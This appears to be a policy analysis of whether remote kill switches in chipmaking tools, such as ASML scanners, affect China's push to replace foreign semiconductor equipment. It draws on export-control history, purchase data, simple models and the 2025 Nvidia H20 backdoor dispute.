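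In 2019, the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) began a campaign to remove American technology. The work occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers. Allen notes that no significant US controls applied to YMTC then, and attributes the campaign to fear of future ones. A buyer can therefore start replacing foreign technology in response to a threat alone, though in this case the threat was of a ban.

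Even if a kill switch doesn't change the total effort that goes into replacing foreign tools, it may change which tools a buyer replaces first. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich report in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that Chinese chipmakers have been replacing American tools with ones from China and other countries, because they doubt that American suppliers are reliable and trustworthy. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation paid for that study and would benefit from looser controls. But Allen, who defends the controls, also heard from industry sources that Chinese customers now require foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

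Distrust of a kill switch might redirect efforts to replace tools. A fab that fears a ban would start by finding substitute tools for its next expansion, while one that fears a switch would start by replacing installed tools that vendors can access remotely, or try to isolate their software.

### What evidence would separate the two explanations

Timing alone will not show whether a switch has an effect separate from that of export bans. Bloomberg's story appeared in May 2024 and the United States tightened its controls that December, so either could explain a rise in orders for Chinese tools in 2025.

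Purchases of foreign machines are more informative, because stockpiling them protects against a ban but not against a switch. China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV scanners in 2024, according to McGuire, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. IO+ puts China's purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. These purchases, many of them made after the story appeared, look like a response to the threat of a ban. Chinese fabs may also have had some fear of a switch but bought the machines anyway, because there were few domestic scanners to buy instead.

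Evidence that kill switches have an effect separate from export bans might include Chinese purchasing rules that mention remote shutdown, or fabs cutting their tools off from vendors' networks. Another sign would be fabs replacing remotely accessible tools sooner than other tools that a ban threatens equally. The clearest evidence would be a country that faced no export ban but began replacing its foreign machines after learning that someone could switch them off remotely.

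## The case that it can slow replacement by keeping sales open

A kill switch could also slow replacement. A government that can disable a machine after the sale has less reason to forbid the sale. If its vendors keep selling, fabs abroad will keep choosing the better foreign machines, and their domestic toolmakers will run short of customers. On this view, buyers would have a new fear that their machines could be disabled, but they would lose the bigger fear of an export ban.

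### An argument borrowed from AI chips

This argument comes from the debate over AI chips, and nobody appears to have made it in print for chipmaking tools. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made an early version of it in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They propose a security module that would stop a data-centre chip from working unless it held a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. Chip firms that built in such features would get promises about access to export markets. For example, Washington might agree not to extend its controls to new countries, or might stop refusing by default to license sales to lower-risk customers in China. They warn that the alternative, broad controls, risks the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains.

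Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a more detailed plan in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The rules at the time let a firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Burga would cut this to 200 in the less trusted of these countries, but keep the higher limit for chips with certified security features. A 2016 American rule set a precedent by exempting sensitive data from normal export restrictions if it met a strict encryption standard. All the major US cloud providers now offer storage that meets the standard.

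Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if governments could check how buyers use exported chips, they might not need sweeping bans, and American firms could earn more.

These proposals differ on China, the case that matters most for tools. CNAS would allow some Chinese customers. Burga would exclude China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the safeguards. Burga thinks the approach could work for other products that makers can modify to be safer, such as desktop DNA synthesizers, but does not mention chipmaking tools.

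People who want to slow China's chip industry usually call for tighter controls on tools, without offering sales in return. McGuire wants Washington to suspend its allies' exemptions from American extraterritorial controls until their own rules match American ones. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* accepts that some chips get past export controls and recommends concentrating on tools, repair parts and service, with the long-term aim of undermining China's self-sufficiency. People who would keep sales open also want to delay that self-sufficiency, but they think cutting off supply would speed it up.

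### Why toolmakers need production lines to learn on

A new chipmaking tool can work well in its maker's laboratory and still fail in a fab. The laboratory might process a few hundred wafers, while a production line runs day and night, and some problems appear only after months of this use, such as a part that sheds particles as it wears. The toolmaker also needs to know how its machine affects the steps before and after it, which it can learn only in a fab.

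A fab usually tests a new tool in stages. It first runs blank or test wafers, then splits a batch of production wafers, with half going through the new machine and half through one it already uses. Engineers compare the defects and yields of the two halves. If the results are close enough, the fab gives the new machine more work and tracks how often it breaks down. The toolmaker fixes any problems, and the tests start again. This can take a year or more, and it uses up wafers, floor space and the time of engineers who are needed for other work.

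A cheap machine is often not worth this trouble. Suppose a fab sells $2 billion of chips a year and a new etcher handles 5% of its output. If the etcher ruins an extra 2% of those chips, the fab loses $2 million a year, so a $1 million discount on the machine would not cover the first year's losses. While a better foreign etcher is on sale, a manager has little reason to take the risk.

Under an export ban, a fab manager may have to choose between a mediocre domestic tool and no tool at all. The domestic toolmaker then gets trials of its tools and income to pay for improvements. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) makes the same argument about bans on AI chips, which it says give Chinese suppliers a stronger incentive and a larger market. Continued sales also help the foreign vendor stay ahead. A report on tool controls carried by The Republic of Agora (2024)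 warns that lost sales may leave leading American firms with less to invest in innovation, and that some of the lost revenue goes to their foreign competitors.

The best evidence that losing access spurs innovation comes from an older and broader export rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian products with military uses. It compares Chinese firms that imported the restricted goods with firms that imported goods the rule narrowly excluded. The firms affected by the rule imported much less of the controlled products, and increased research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. Patents in related technologies rose by 65.1%.

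This supports the idea that keeping sales open avoids provoking some innovation in the buyer's country, but patents and research budgets do not show whether the firms ended up with good substitutes. The study also compares restricted goods with unrestricted ones, and a machine with a kill switch fits neither category.

Open sales would also hold back some toolmakers less than others. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough to win customers, so foreign competition would hurt their makers less than a company trying to sell its first immersion scanner. And a government can order its fabs to try domestic machines, whatever their managers prefer.

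### Trading a likely ban for an unlikely shutdown

The worked example shows how large the effect could be. Without a switch, the buyer sees a 50% chance of a ban. If the seller's government adopts a switch and relaxes its controls, the chance of a ban falls to 10%, but there is a 2% chance that the government uses the switch to shut the tools down. The last column shows the result if the buyer thinks the chance of a shutdown is 5% instead.

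| Precaution | No switch, 50% chance of a ban | Switch, 10% chance of a ban, 2% of a shutdown | Switch, 10% chance of a ban, 5% of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12 | 15 |
| Stockpile | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Domestic programme | 18 | 10.4 | 11 |
| Both | 16 | 14 | 14.6 |

Without the switch, the state stockpiles and builds its own tools, but if there is a switch that it mostly trusts, it only stockpiles. This also leaves the seller's government with more leverage, since a country with only a stockpile would lose 100 in a shutdown, while one with a working domestic programme would lose 20.

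The margin is thin, though, at 10 against 10.4. If b is the chance of a ban and p the chance of a shutdown, both written as fractions, the stockpile costs 5 + 30b + 100p and the programme costs 8 + 20b + 20p. The programme is therefore cheaper whenever

10b + 80p > 3

One percentage point of shutdown risk matters as much to the buyer as eight points of ban risk. With p at 2%, the buyer prefers the stockpile only if it thinks the chance of a ban is below 14%. A vague hint that sales will continue would therefore not be enough to persuade it.

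The argument for conditional sales is much stronger for a country that has not yet started its own programme. Such a country faces an up-front cost of 8. One that has already spent half of that needs only 4 more to finish, which lowers its total to 6.4, well below the stockpile's 10. China has been paying for its programme for years, so a bargain that might have deterred Beijing from building its own tools at the start could come too late to make it stop.

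### The Yoon model

The closest formal support comes from the game-theoretic model mentioned earlier, by Jiho Yoon and four co-authors in *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises the model as linking export controls, the firms that must comply with them, and a rival nation that can evade them or develop its own technology. In the model, very strict controls can speed up the rival's innovation, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. Controls work best when the government calibrates its enforcement and the firms can afford to comply.

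That result is about how strict controls should be, and it applies to kill switches only by extension. A toy calculation, not from Yoon and colleagues, shows how it might apply. Let s be the strictness of the controls, from 0 for free sale to 1 for a total ban. Suppose the rival gains 100(1 − s) units of capability from imports and builds another 100s² at home because of the controls. The seller's government wants to minimize the total, so its best choice is s = 0.5, where the total is 75.

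If a switch lets that government cancel half of what the rival gains from imports, the total becomes 50(1 − s) + 100s². The best choice is then s = 0.25, where the total is 43.75. A government with a switch would therefore choose looser controls, as the argument for conditional sales predicts. But the rival may also fear the switch. If that fear leads it to build as much at home as an extra 0.5 of strictness would, the lowest possible total is 75, the same as without a switch.

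All of this depends on how strongly the rival reacts to pressure, and the Yoon result does not settle that for chip tools. If China is already doing nearly all it can, stricter controls would do the seller little harm, and relaxing them would bring less benefit. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, is more favourable to pressure. It models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and concludes that the United States can use its lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China.

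### Whether both governments would accept the bargain

A kill switch can keep sales open only if the seller's government believes it makes them safe. Even a perfect switch cannot take back chips made before the shutdown. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that China's several hundred DUV machines could almost certainly print high-end chips by the million. A government that worries about those chips now, rather than about a future breakout, gains little from being able to stop the machines later.

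The switch also has to resist tampering in a building that the buyer controls. For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that large numbers offer some protection, because a state laboratory might break into a single chip but could not plausibly do the same to thousands one by one. This protection is much weaker for scanners, since China has only hundreds of them, each worth far more than a chip, and a team could spend months on one. However, a vendor's engineers visit scanners regularly and might notice tampering, while such visits are harder to arrange for chips scattered across data centres.

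A switch would keep sales open only where a government would otherwise have banned them. Foreign toolmakers already sell a great deal in China without any public deal to install switches in return for access. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, non-American toolmakers can sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to Chinese entities that American firms may not supply. A switch could preserve sales if, for instance, Congress dropped the MATCH Act in exchange for one, but no sponsor of that bill is known to have offered such a trade.

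The buyer's government has to accept the machine as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to find it unacceptable for one party to be able to disable hardware remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which discusses the dispute over alleged back doors in Nvidia's chips, adds that built-in enforcement may let foreign competitors offer alternatives that buyers trust more. If the same happened with chipmaking tools, buyers would turn to the domestic industry that the switch was meant to hold back. Janet Egan, also at CNAS, doubts that even ordinary sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

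A buyer may still prefer a scanner with a kill switch to no scanner, but the buyer can purchase that scanner and keep funding a domestic one.

### Secrecy

A secret switch would keep sales open without adding to the buyer's fear, for as long as it stayed secret. In the worked example, a buyer that expects a 10% chance of a ban and knows of no switch chooses the stockpile, which costs 8, over the programme, which costs 10.

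However, a hidden switch cannot deter a state from leaving a treaty, because the state would not know that it could lose its machines. The seller could still stop the machines afterwards, but by then the breakout would have begun.

Discovery would also give the buyer more reason to replace the machines. If it raised the buyer's estimate of a shutdown to 10%, the stockpile would cost 18 and the programme 12. The buyer would have reason to suspect other hidden functions too, including in machines from vendors that had never installed one. Nobody knows how long the secret would last, but many suppliers and service engineers handle a scanner, and the buyer has years to examine it. CNAS argues that controls on chips do not need secret monitoring or insecure "back doors".

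The reported ASML switch has some of the disadvantages of both secrecy and openness, because foreign officials know enough to worry but have no published rule to reassure them.

### Public guarantees

A seller could instead announce the switch and promise to use it only for a stated reason, such as the buyer leaving an AI treaty. A buyer that believed the promise and meant to stay in the treaty would have little to fear. Similarly, in the model of economic coercion, a dominant country that commits to limiting its demands gives others less reason to avoid its products.

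But governments change the terms after a sale. In April 2024, Fortune reported that Washington was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms had bought before Dutch controls took effect that January. An owner that had followed every rule when it bought a machine could still have lost support for it. Lawfare (2026) describes American export law as swinging between strict and lax because politicians find it hard to impose large losses on American companies. It also reports that Washington cut off access to Anthropic's latest AI models and restored it 18 days later.

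A buyer that watches these swings would struggle to believe a promise of steady sales or of restraint with the switch. It might also act on a threat the seller never carries out. In July 2019, Japan announced possible export controls on three materials South Korean chipmakers needed. Japan did not restrict exports in practice, but *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) found that the announcement alone changed how Korean producers behaved, in very different ways for the three materials.

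A seller could back its promise with money, for example by placing a large sum with a neutral bank, which would pay the buyer if an arbitrator found a shutdown unjustified. That would reduce the buyer's loss, though no sum would fully reassure a government that expected to need the chips in a war. The seller could also let the buyer inspect the shutdown function to confirm that it has no other uses, but an inspection might show the buyer how to disable it. No such guarantee exists for chip tools, so nobody knows whether a buyer would cut its spending on domestic machines in return for one.

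### Shared control

Several parties could hold the switch together, so that no government could use it alone. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement for large AI training runs, which would start only after all required parties approved them.

Suppose three governments vote on each proposed shutdown. Each votes for a justified shutdown 90% of the time and for an unjustified one 10% of the time, independently of the others.

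| Who must agree | Chance that an unjustified shutdown passes | Chance that a justified shutdown passes |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 10% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two votes out of three protects the buyer better than leaving the decision to one government, and it also makes justified shutdowns more likely to succeed. Requiring all three votes protects the buyer best, but more than a quarter of justified shutdowns then fail, and a state planning a breakout might take that chance.

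The weak assumption here is that the governments sharing control would vote independently. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments have the best claim to a vote on scanners, and they are allies. If they always voted together, sharing control would protect a Chinese buyer no better than leaving it to one of them. Including a neutral member would help more. Giving the buyer a veto would remove its fear of a shutdown entirely, but the switch could then never stop a breakout.

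A buyer would prefer a switch that leaves the machine running until the parties jointly send a command to stop, but a fab might defeat this kind by disconnecting the machine. A seller worried about breakout would prefer a switch that stops the machine unless the parties keep renewing a licence, because disconnecting would not help. If renewal needs everyone's approval, though, a single party that fails to answer could halt an innocent fab.

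For AI chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds only concepts for sharing the power to disable them, with no detailed design. It also identifies no prototype for joint approval of training runs, and lists unsolved questions about who holds the cryptographic keys, how to choose the members of the approving group, and what to do when a member does not respond. Scanner vendors would have to solve the same problems for machines that last for decades, and the alliances in the original agreement may end before the owners stop using them.

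Even a well-designed vote would cover only the switch. The American request to stop servicing Chinese-owned machines could be carried out without a shutdown command, and a government that lost a vote could still order its vendor's engineers home. To reassure a buyer that fears any form of disablement, the parties would also have to share control over service and spare parts. Each vendor's government would have to give up its current ability to threaten, on its own, to withhold them.

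## What China's equipment push was responding to

China was trying to build its own chipmaking tools 18 years before Bloomberg reported a kill switch in ASML's machines, so the report can at most have sped up work already under way. To judge whether it did, it helps to know what had frightened the Chinese government before 2024, especially the two occasions when American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Chinese fabs.

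China's 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, identified lithography as a strategic technology. A state project for chipmaking equipment began in 2008. In 2014 Beijing set up a national chip fund, which invested the following year in AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools.

A technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, appeared in September 2015. According to CSIS, it called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and to produce immersion DUV scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. No government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV scanner to China until July 2019, when the Dutch did so at American urging. The roadmap's stated motives are domestic demand, self-sufficiency, national security and a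 hold on strategic markets. They do not include concern about machines that foreigners could switch off.

These dates support Allen's point that China's ambition came before the modern controls, which he dates from 2018. But the United States had tried for decades to reserve advanced chip tools for its allies while letting China buy older ones, and an American policy review from 2002 described this approach explicitly. Chinese planners in 2006 already knew that China could not buy the best machines. Fear of dependence and industrial ambition probably both drove the equipment push from the start.

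| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | China | Science plan calls for self-sufficiency in semiconductors |
| 2008 | China | State project for chipmaking equipment begins |
| 2014 | China | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan |
| September 2015 | China | Roadmap sets deadlines for domestic DUV and EUV scanners |
| April 2018 | United States | Ban on supplying ZTE |
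| October 2018 | United States | Ban on supplying Fujian Jinhua without a licence |
| May 2019 | United States | Similar restrictions on Huawei |
| July 2019 | Netherlands | Block on an EUV scanner bound for SMIC |
| October 2019 | China | Second national chip fund, about 204 billion yuan |
| December 2020 | United States | Restrictions on SMIC, mainly for the most advanced tools |
| October 2022 | United States | Country-wide controls on advanced tools and on help from American citizens |
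| July 2023 | Japan | Controls on 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Controls on the better immersion scanners |
| 21 May 2024 | Bloomberg | Report of the ASML kill switch |
| 24 May 2024 | China | Third national chip fund, 344 billion yuan |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on more tools and on high-bandwidth memory |
| Late 2025 | China | Reported requirement that half of a new fab's tools be domestic |
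| 2026 | China | Five-year plan for 2026–30 |

### ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks because it could not get the American parts its products needed. The government lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine.

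Nobody had disabled a machine, but according to CSIS, speeches by Xi Jinping and other leaders show that they saw the episode as a turning point. CSIS also says the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said the episode had shown that China's mobile payments could not compete without chips and operating systems.

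Fujian Jinhua's experience was much closer to disablement. The company had used local government money to build a multibillion-dollar fab for DRAM, the working memory in computers, and was just starting trial production. Its American rival Micron accused it of using stolen designs. On 29 October 2018, the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply companies on the list, and officials usually refuse it. Engineers from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA soon left the fab. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, also suspended its work.

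The Financial Times reported in January 2019 that Jinhua expected to halt production that March. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) also describes production stopping within months. The planned mass production did not follow. An American court acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges in February 2024, more than five years after the engineers left, but the company stayed on the Entity List. The Information reported that spring that Jinhua had joined a Huawei-led group working on memory for AI chips, so it evidently survived in some form.

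It is hard to say how much of the damage came from service denial, because Jinhua lost new tools, spare parts, visiting engineers and its technology partner within a few days. Jinhua was also unusually vulnerable because it was still installing and tuning its machines, so it needed the vendors' engineers more than a fab that had run its machines for years.

Other companies could learn from this without going through it themselves. YMTC, which relied on the same American suppliers, began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019 and formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers as part of it. CSIS presents the campaign as a response to ZTE. Judging by the timing, Jinhua's collapse a few months earlier probably made the danger look more immediate to YMTC, since it is a memory maker.

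### YMTC after October 2022

YMTC's fear came true three years later. The American rules of October 2022 covered flash memory chips, which store data in phones and drives, if they had 128 or more layers of cells. American citizens and residents now needed a licence to help Chinese fabs make such chips, and YMTC was already making them. On 12 October the Wall Street Journal reported that suppliers including KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting the machines installed at YMTC, paused installing new ones and begun to withdraw their staff. The US government added YMTC to the Entity List in December.

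The market research firm TrendForce predicted that YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024, but that proved wrong. In October 2023 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a consumer drive and judged it the most advanced flash memory it had seen on sale. YMTC could have made that chip before its suppliers left, but it kept producing and was still planning to expand in 2026.

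Some of ChinaTalk's experts expect advanced etching tools to stop within a year without the vendor's help. But YMTC kept its lines going without that help, even though flash memory needs very deep and precise etching and Lam leads the market for such tools. Stored parts, local engineers and independent parts dealers may all have helped.

YMTC's growth suffered more. The company cut staff in early 2023 and could not equip its next fab as planned. CSIS says earlier controls "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese flash memory. The loss of engineers was only part of YMTC's trouble, since Apple also dropped a plan to use its chips.

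YMTC then bought Chinese tools. State investors put about $7 billion into the company, and the South China Morning Post reported in April 2023 that it had placed large orders with domestic suppliers, including Naura, China's biggest toolmaker. By November, according to the Financial Times, YMTC had spent that money and raised billions more, partly because replacing foreign equipment had cost more than it expected. This is good evidence that disablement speeds up replacement once it has happened. The evidence that a threat is enough comes from YMTC's 2019 campaign.

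Neither case shows what would happen to a fab that lost its scanner vendor. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers in October 2022, but its other engineers could still serve them.

### Three days in May 2024

Bloomberg published its story on 21 May 2024. Three days later, China registered the third phase of its national chip fund, which at 344 billion yuan was slightly larger than the first two phases combined. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts the sum at $48 billion and reports that this phase concentrates on the supply chain for lithography. The government expects the fund to attract another 1.38 trillion yuan of private money.

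The fund was too large to have been assembled in the three days after the kill switch story. Reuters had reported the previous September that China was about to launch a fund of around 300 billion yuan, with chipmaking equipment as a main target. China's decision to put much more money into tools therefore came before the story, and the American, Japanese and Dutch controls of 2022 and 2023 explain it well enough.

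Later measures could in principle have been partly a response to the kill-switch story. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that officials were telling companies that wanted to build or expand a fab to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, though Beijing had not published such a rule. Officials reportedly allowed exceptions for advanced production lines where Chinese tools were not yet available. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* estimates that the requirement threatens $18 billion in annual American sales.

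The rule would be an odd way to guard against a kill switch in ASML's scanners. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chip tools, so a fab with typical spending can import every scanner, buy most of its other tools at home and still comply. The exceptions also help the fabs that have the most reason to worry about their scanners. The rule fits better with a pattern that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes, in which Beijing restricts foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms become more capable. However, officials who feared a switch might have written the same rule, because there was no good domestic scanner for fabs to buy.

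The five-year plan for 2026–30 is no more specific. According to Global Times, it calls for decisive breakthroughs in chips, industrial machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, new materials and biomanufacturing. A general wish for self-reliance would produce the same list whether or not one of those products contained a shutdown function. American Affairs (2026) argues that making chip equipment at home has become Beijing's top industrial priority because of American export controls.

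In May 2026, Global Times used ASML's troubles to argue for self-reliance. The article discusses bans on sales and servicing and American pressure on allies, but not remote shutdown, which would have been an obvious point to include. The Chinese executives quoted by Nikkei Asia likewise talk about export controls, and about the poor yields their customers accept to use domestic tools. This is weak evidence that the kill-switch story made little difference. Officials who suspected their machines might keep quiet, though in 2025 they publicly raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's AI chips.

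### What China kept buying

While China paid for domestic tools, its imports of chipmaking equipment also grew, from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025, or about 19% a year. *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026), from the Washington think tank Silverado, takes the 2025 figure from Chinese customs statistics.

The American share of these imports fell from 23% to 9%, but direct imports from the United States rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. American toolmakers also ship more and more from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, so customs figures greatly understate how much equipment China buys from American companies. CSIS compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales in China with American exports of such equipment to China. The two were almost equal in 2016, but by 2024 the sales were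 3.1 times the exports.

Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) reports that total imports grew 17% in 2024. Growth slowed to 4% in 2025, the first full year after Bloomberg's story. The toolmakers had already predicted a slowdown. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a separate Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. CSIS infers that many machines were still waiting for installation. Fear of a switch could also have caused the slowdown, but the toolmakers' explanation is simpler.

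China's scanner purchases closely tracked changes in the export rules. The Dutch controls took effect in September 2023, but existing licences let ASML keep shipping the affected machines until the end of the year. In October the United States extended its restrictions to an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, as the South China Morning Post reported. Each announcement gave fabs a reason to order before the next one. Before Bloomberg's story appeared, Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said China was buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

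China bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, according to SpaceWar's account of a congressional investigation. Nikkei Asia puts China's purchases from ASML in 2024 at €8.92 billion, or 41% of the company's machine sales. In 2025, when ASML expected Chinese demand to weaken anyway, the share was 33%, which works out to about €8.1 billion, roughly 9% less than in 2024.

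*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of the resulting fleet and reports that 270 ASML scanners could make seven-nanometre chips. The count appears to come from a September 2026 analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) cites the same analysis for its similar claim that China bought several hundred ASML systems and received as many as 90 DUV scanners in a year.

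*Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography writer @lithos_graphein, estimates that 350 advanced scanners are in operation, which is close to the figure of 343. If both figures are about right, most of the 343 machines are at work in fabs rather than stockpiled. They add to what China can produce, but also to what it would lose if ASML stopped them.

Some fabs seem to be stockpiling machines. According to *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 that cites the Financial Times, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT have bought enough DUV scanners to cover three years of expansion.

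### What heavy buying says about fear of a switch

A fab would not buy three years' worth of scanners if it were sure someone would switch them off, so these purchases put a limit, though a very loose one, on how likely buyers can think a shutdown is. Suppose a scanner costs 100 and would earn 300 over its life, and the alternative is to have no scanner. If a shutdown could come only on the first day, buying the scanner would still be profitable on average as long as the chance of a shutdown was below two in three. If the shutdown came later, after the scanner had earned something, the fab could accept an even higher chance.

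So these purchases are consistent with a perceived shutdown risk of 1% or 30%. In the earlier worked example, a risk of 1.25% was enough to make a domestic programme cheaper than a stockpile. A government could therefore spend more on domestic tools because of the switch while its fabs kept buying from ASML.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies, so a difference between the fabs' priorities and the state's worries doesn't explain much about the purchases. Beijing could have told those companies to stop buying, but it evidently preferred machines it might lose to having none.

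The 2024 deliveries are also weak evidence because a scanner commonly takes a year or more to arrive after the order, so Chinese fabs had probably ordered most of them before anyone outside a few governments had heard of the switch. The reported purchases by YMTC and CXMT are stronger evidence because they were still being reported in September 2026, more than two years after the story about the switch. They suggest that the story did not deter Chinese fabs from buying ASML's machines.

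Buying foreign tools can also help China replace them. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese firms often buy foreign machines to take apart and study. An engineer at Naura said chipmakers share the data and settings from their best foreign machines with domestic toolmakers, who use them to tune their own machines. A government that fears a kill switch might therefore want more ASML scanners for a few years, both to make chips and to learn from.

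### Whether the controls made Chinese firms innovate more

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly under export controls. Nikkei Asia calculates that the combined revenue of the top five rose by 473% after 2019, which is about 42% a year if the period ends in 2024. But at the same time, Chinese fabs were buying more equipment of every kind and the state was subsidising toolmakers heavily, with Naura alone receiving $1.3 billion in 2021. Without a group of similar firms that faced no controls, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the growth the controls caused.

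Liu and colleagues' study of the 2007 American export rule has a comparison group, which makes it better evidence that losing access to foreign goods encourages innovation. However, replacing an ordinary component is much easier than building a lithography scanner.

Fear can also make companies invest less. Benguria, Choi and colleagues, in *Anxiety or Pain?* (2022), studied Chinese listed companies during the tariff war that began in 2018. They measured each firm's uncertainty about trade policy from the wording of its annual reports, and found that firms whose uncertainty rose cut investment and research spending. A company that cannot tell what it will be able to buy or sell next year has reason to wait. Tariffs mostly threaten a firm's sales, while a cut-off threatens its machines, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a frightened fab will spend more on anything. Among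 Chinese toolmakers, state money has probably outweighed this caution.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, uses supply-chain data to track American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. The study doesn't measure how the Chinese customers responded, but it shows that a Chinese company could lose its American supplier because of controls on other companies. This gave firms outside the controls a reason to look for substitutes too. A government that used a kill switch on one fab should expect the fabs it left running to start looking for replacements as well.

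## How China reacted to fears of remote shutdown in Nvidia chips

In July 2025, Chinese officials complained publicly about a kill switch in an AI chip, the H20, though they have apparently never done so about a chipmaking tool. The H20 complaint is the clearest case of a government giving remote shutdown as a reason to distrust an import. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market for AI chips, had designed the H20 to be weak enough to export to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain itself.

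### What Congress had proposed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version the same month. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Licence holders would also have to report credible signs that a chip had moved, reached the wrong user or been tampered with.

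The bill left open the possibility of a kill switch but did not require one. It gave the department a year to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then two years to require any it judged appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted modifying functionality as slowing a chip down or switching it off. That seems a fair reading, since it is hard to see what else anyone would want to do to a smuggled chip remotely.

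House lawmakers soon tried to close the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July, added a clause stating that nothing in the act directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The CAC may not have seen this draft before it acted. The clause would have given a suspicious reader in Beijing limited comfort anyway, because it does not clearly forbid the department from requiring a kill switch on its own initiative.

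Both texts also suggested that chips with security mechanisms could justify looser export controls, much as supporters of conditional sales had proposed. Beijing reacted to the mechanisms but showed no interest in the offer of looser controls.

### The summons and Nvidia's denial

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the 31 July statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips and that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

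The CAC did not say that it had found a shutdown function in an H20. It named neither the experts nor the security problems, and engineers can master a technology without putting it in a particular chip. The Chinese authorities do not appear to have published a laboratory report since, which would have been far better evidence. They could have got the idea of remote shutdown from public American proposals, such as CNAS's 2024 design for chips that stop working without a current licence.

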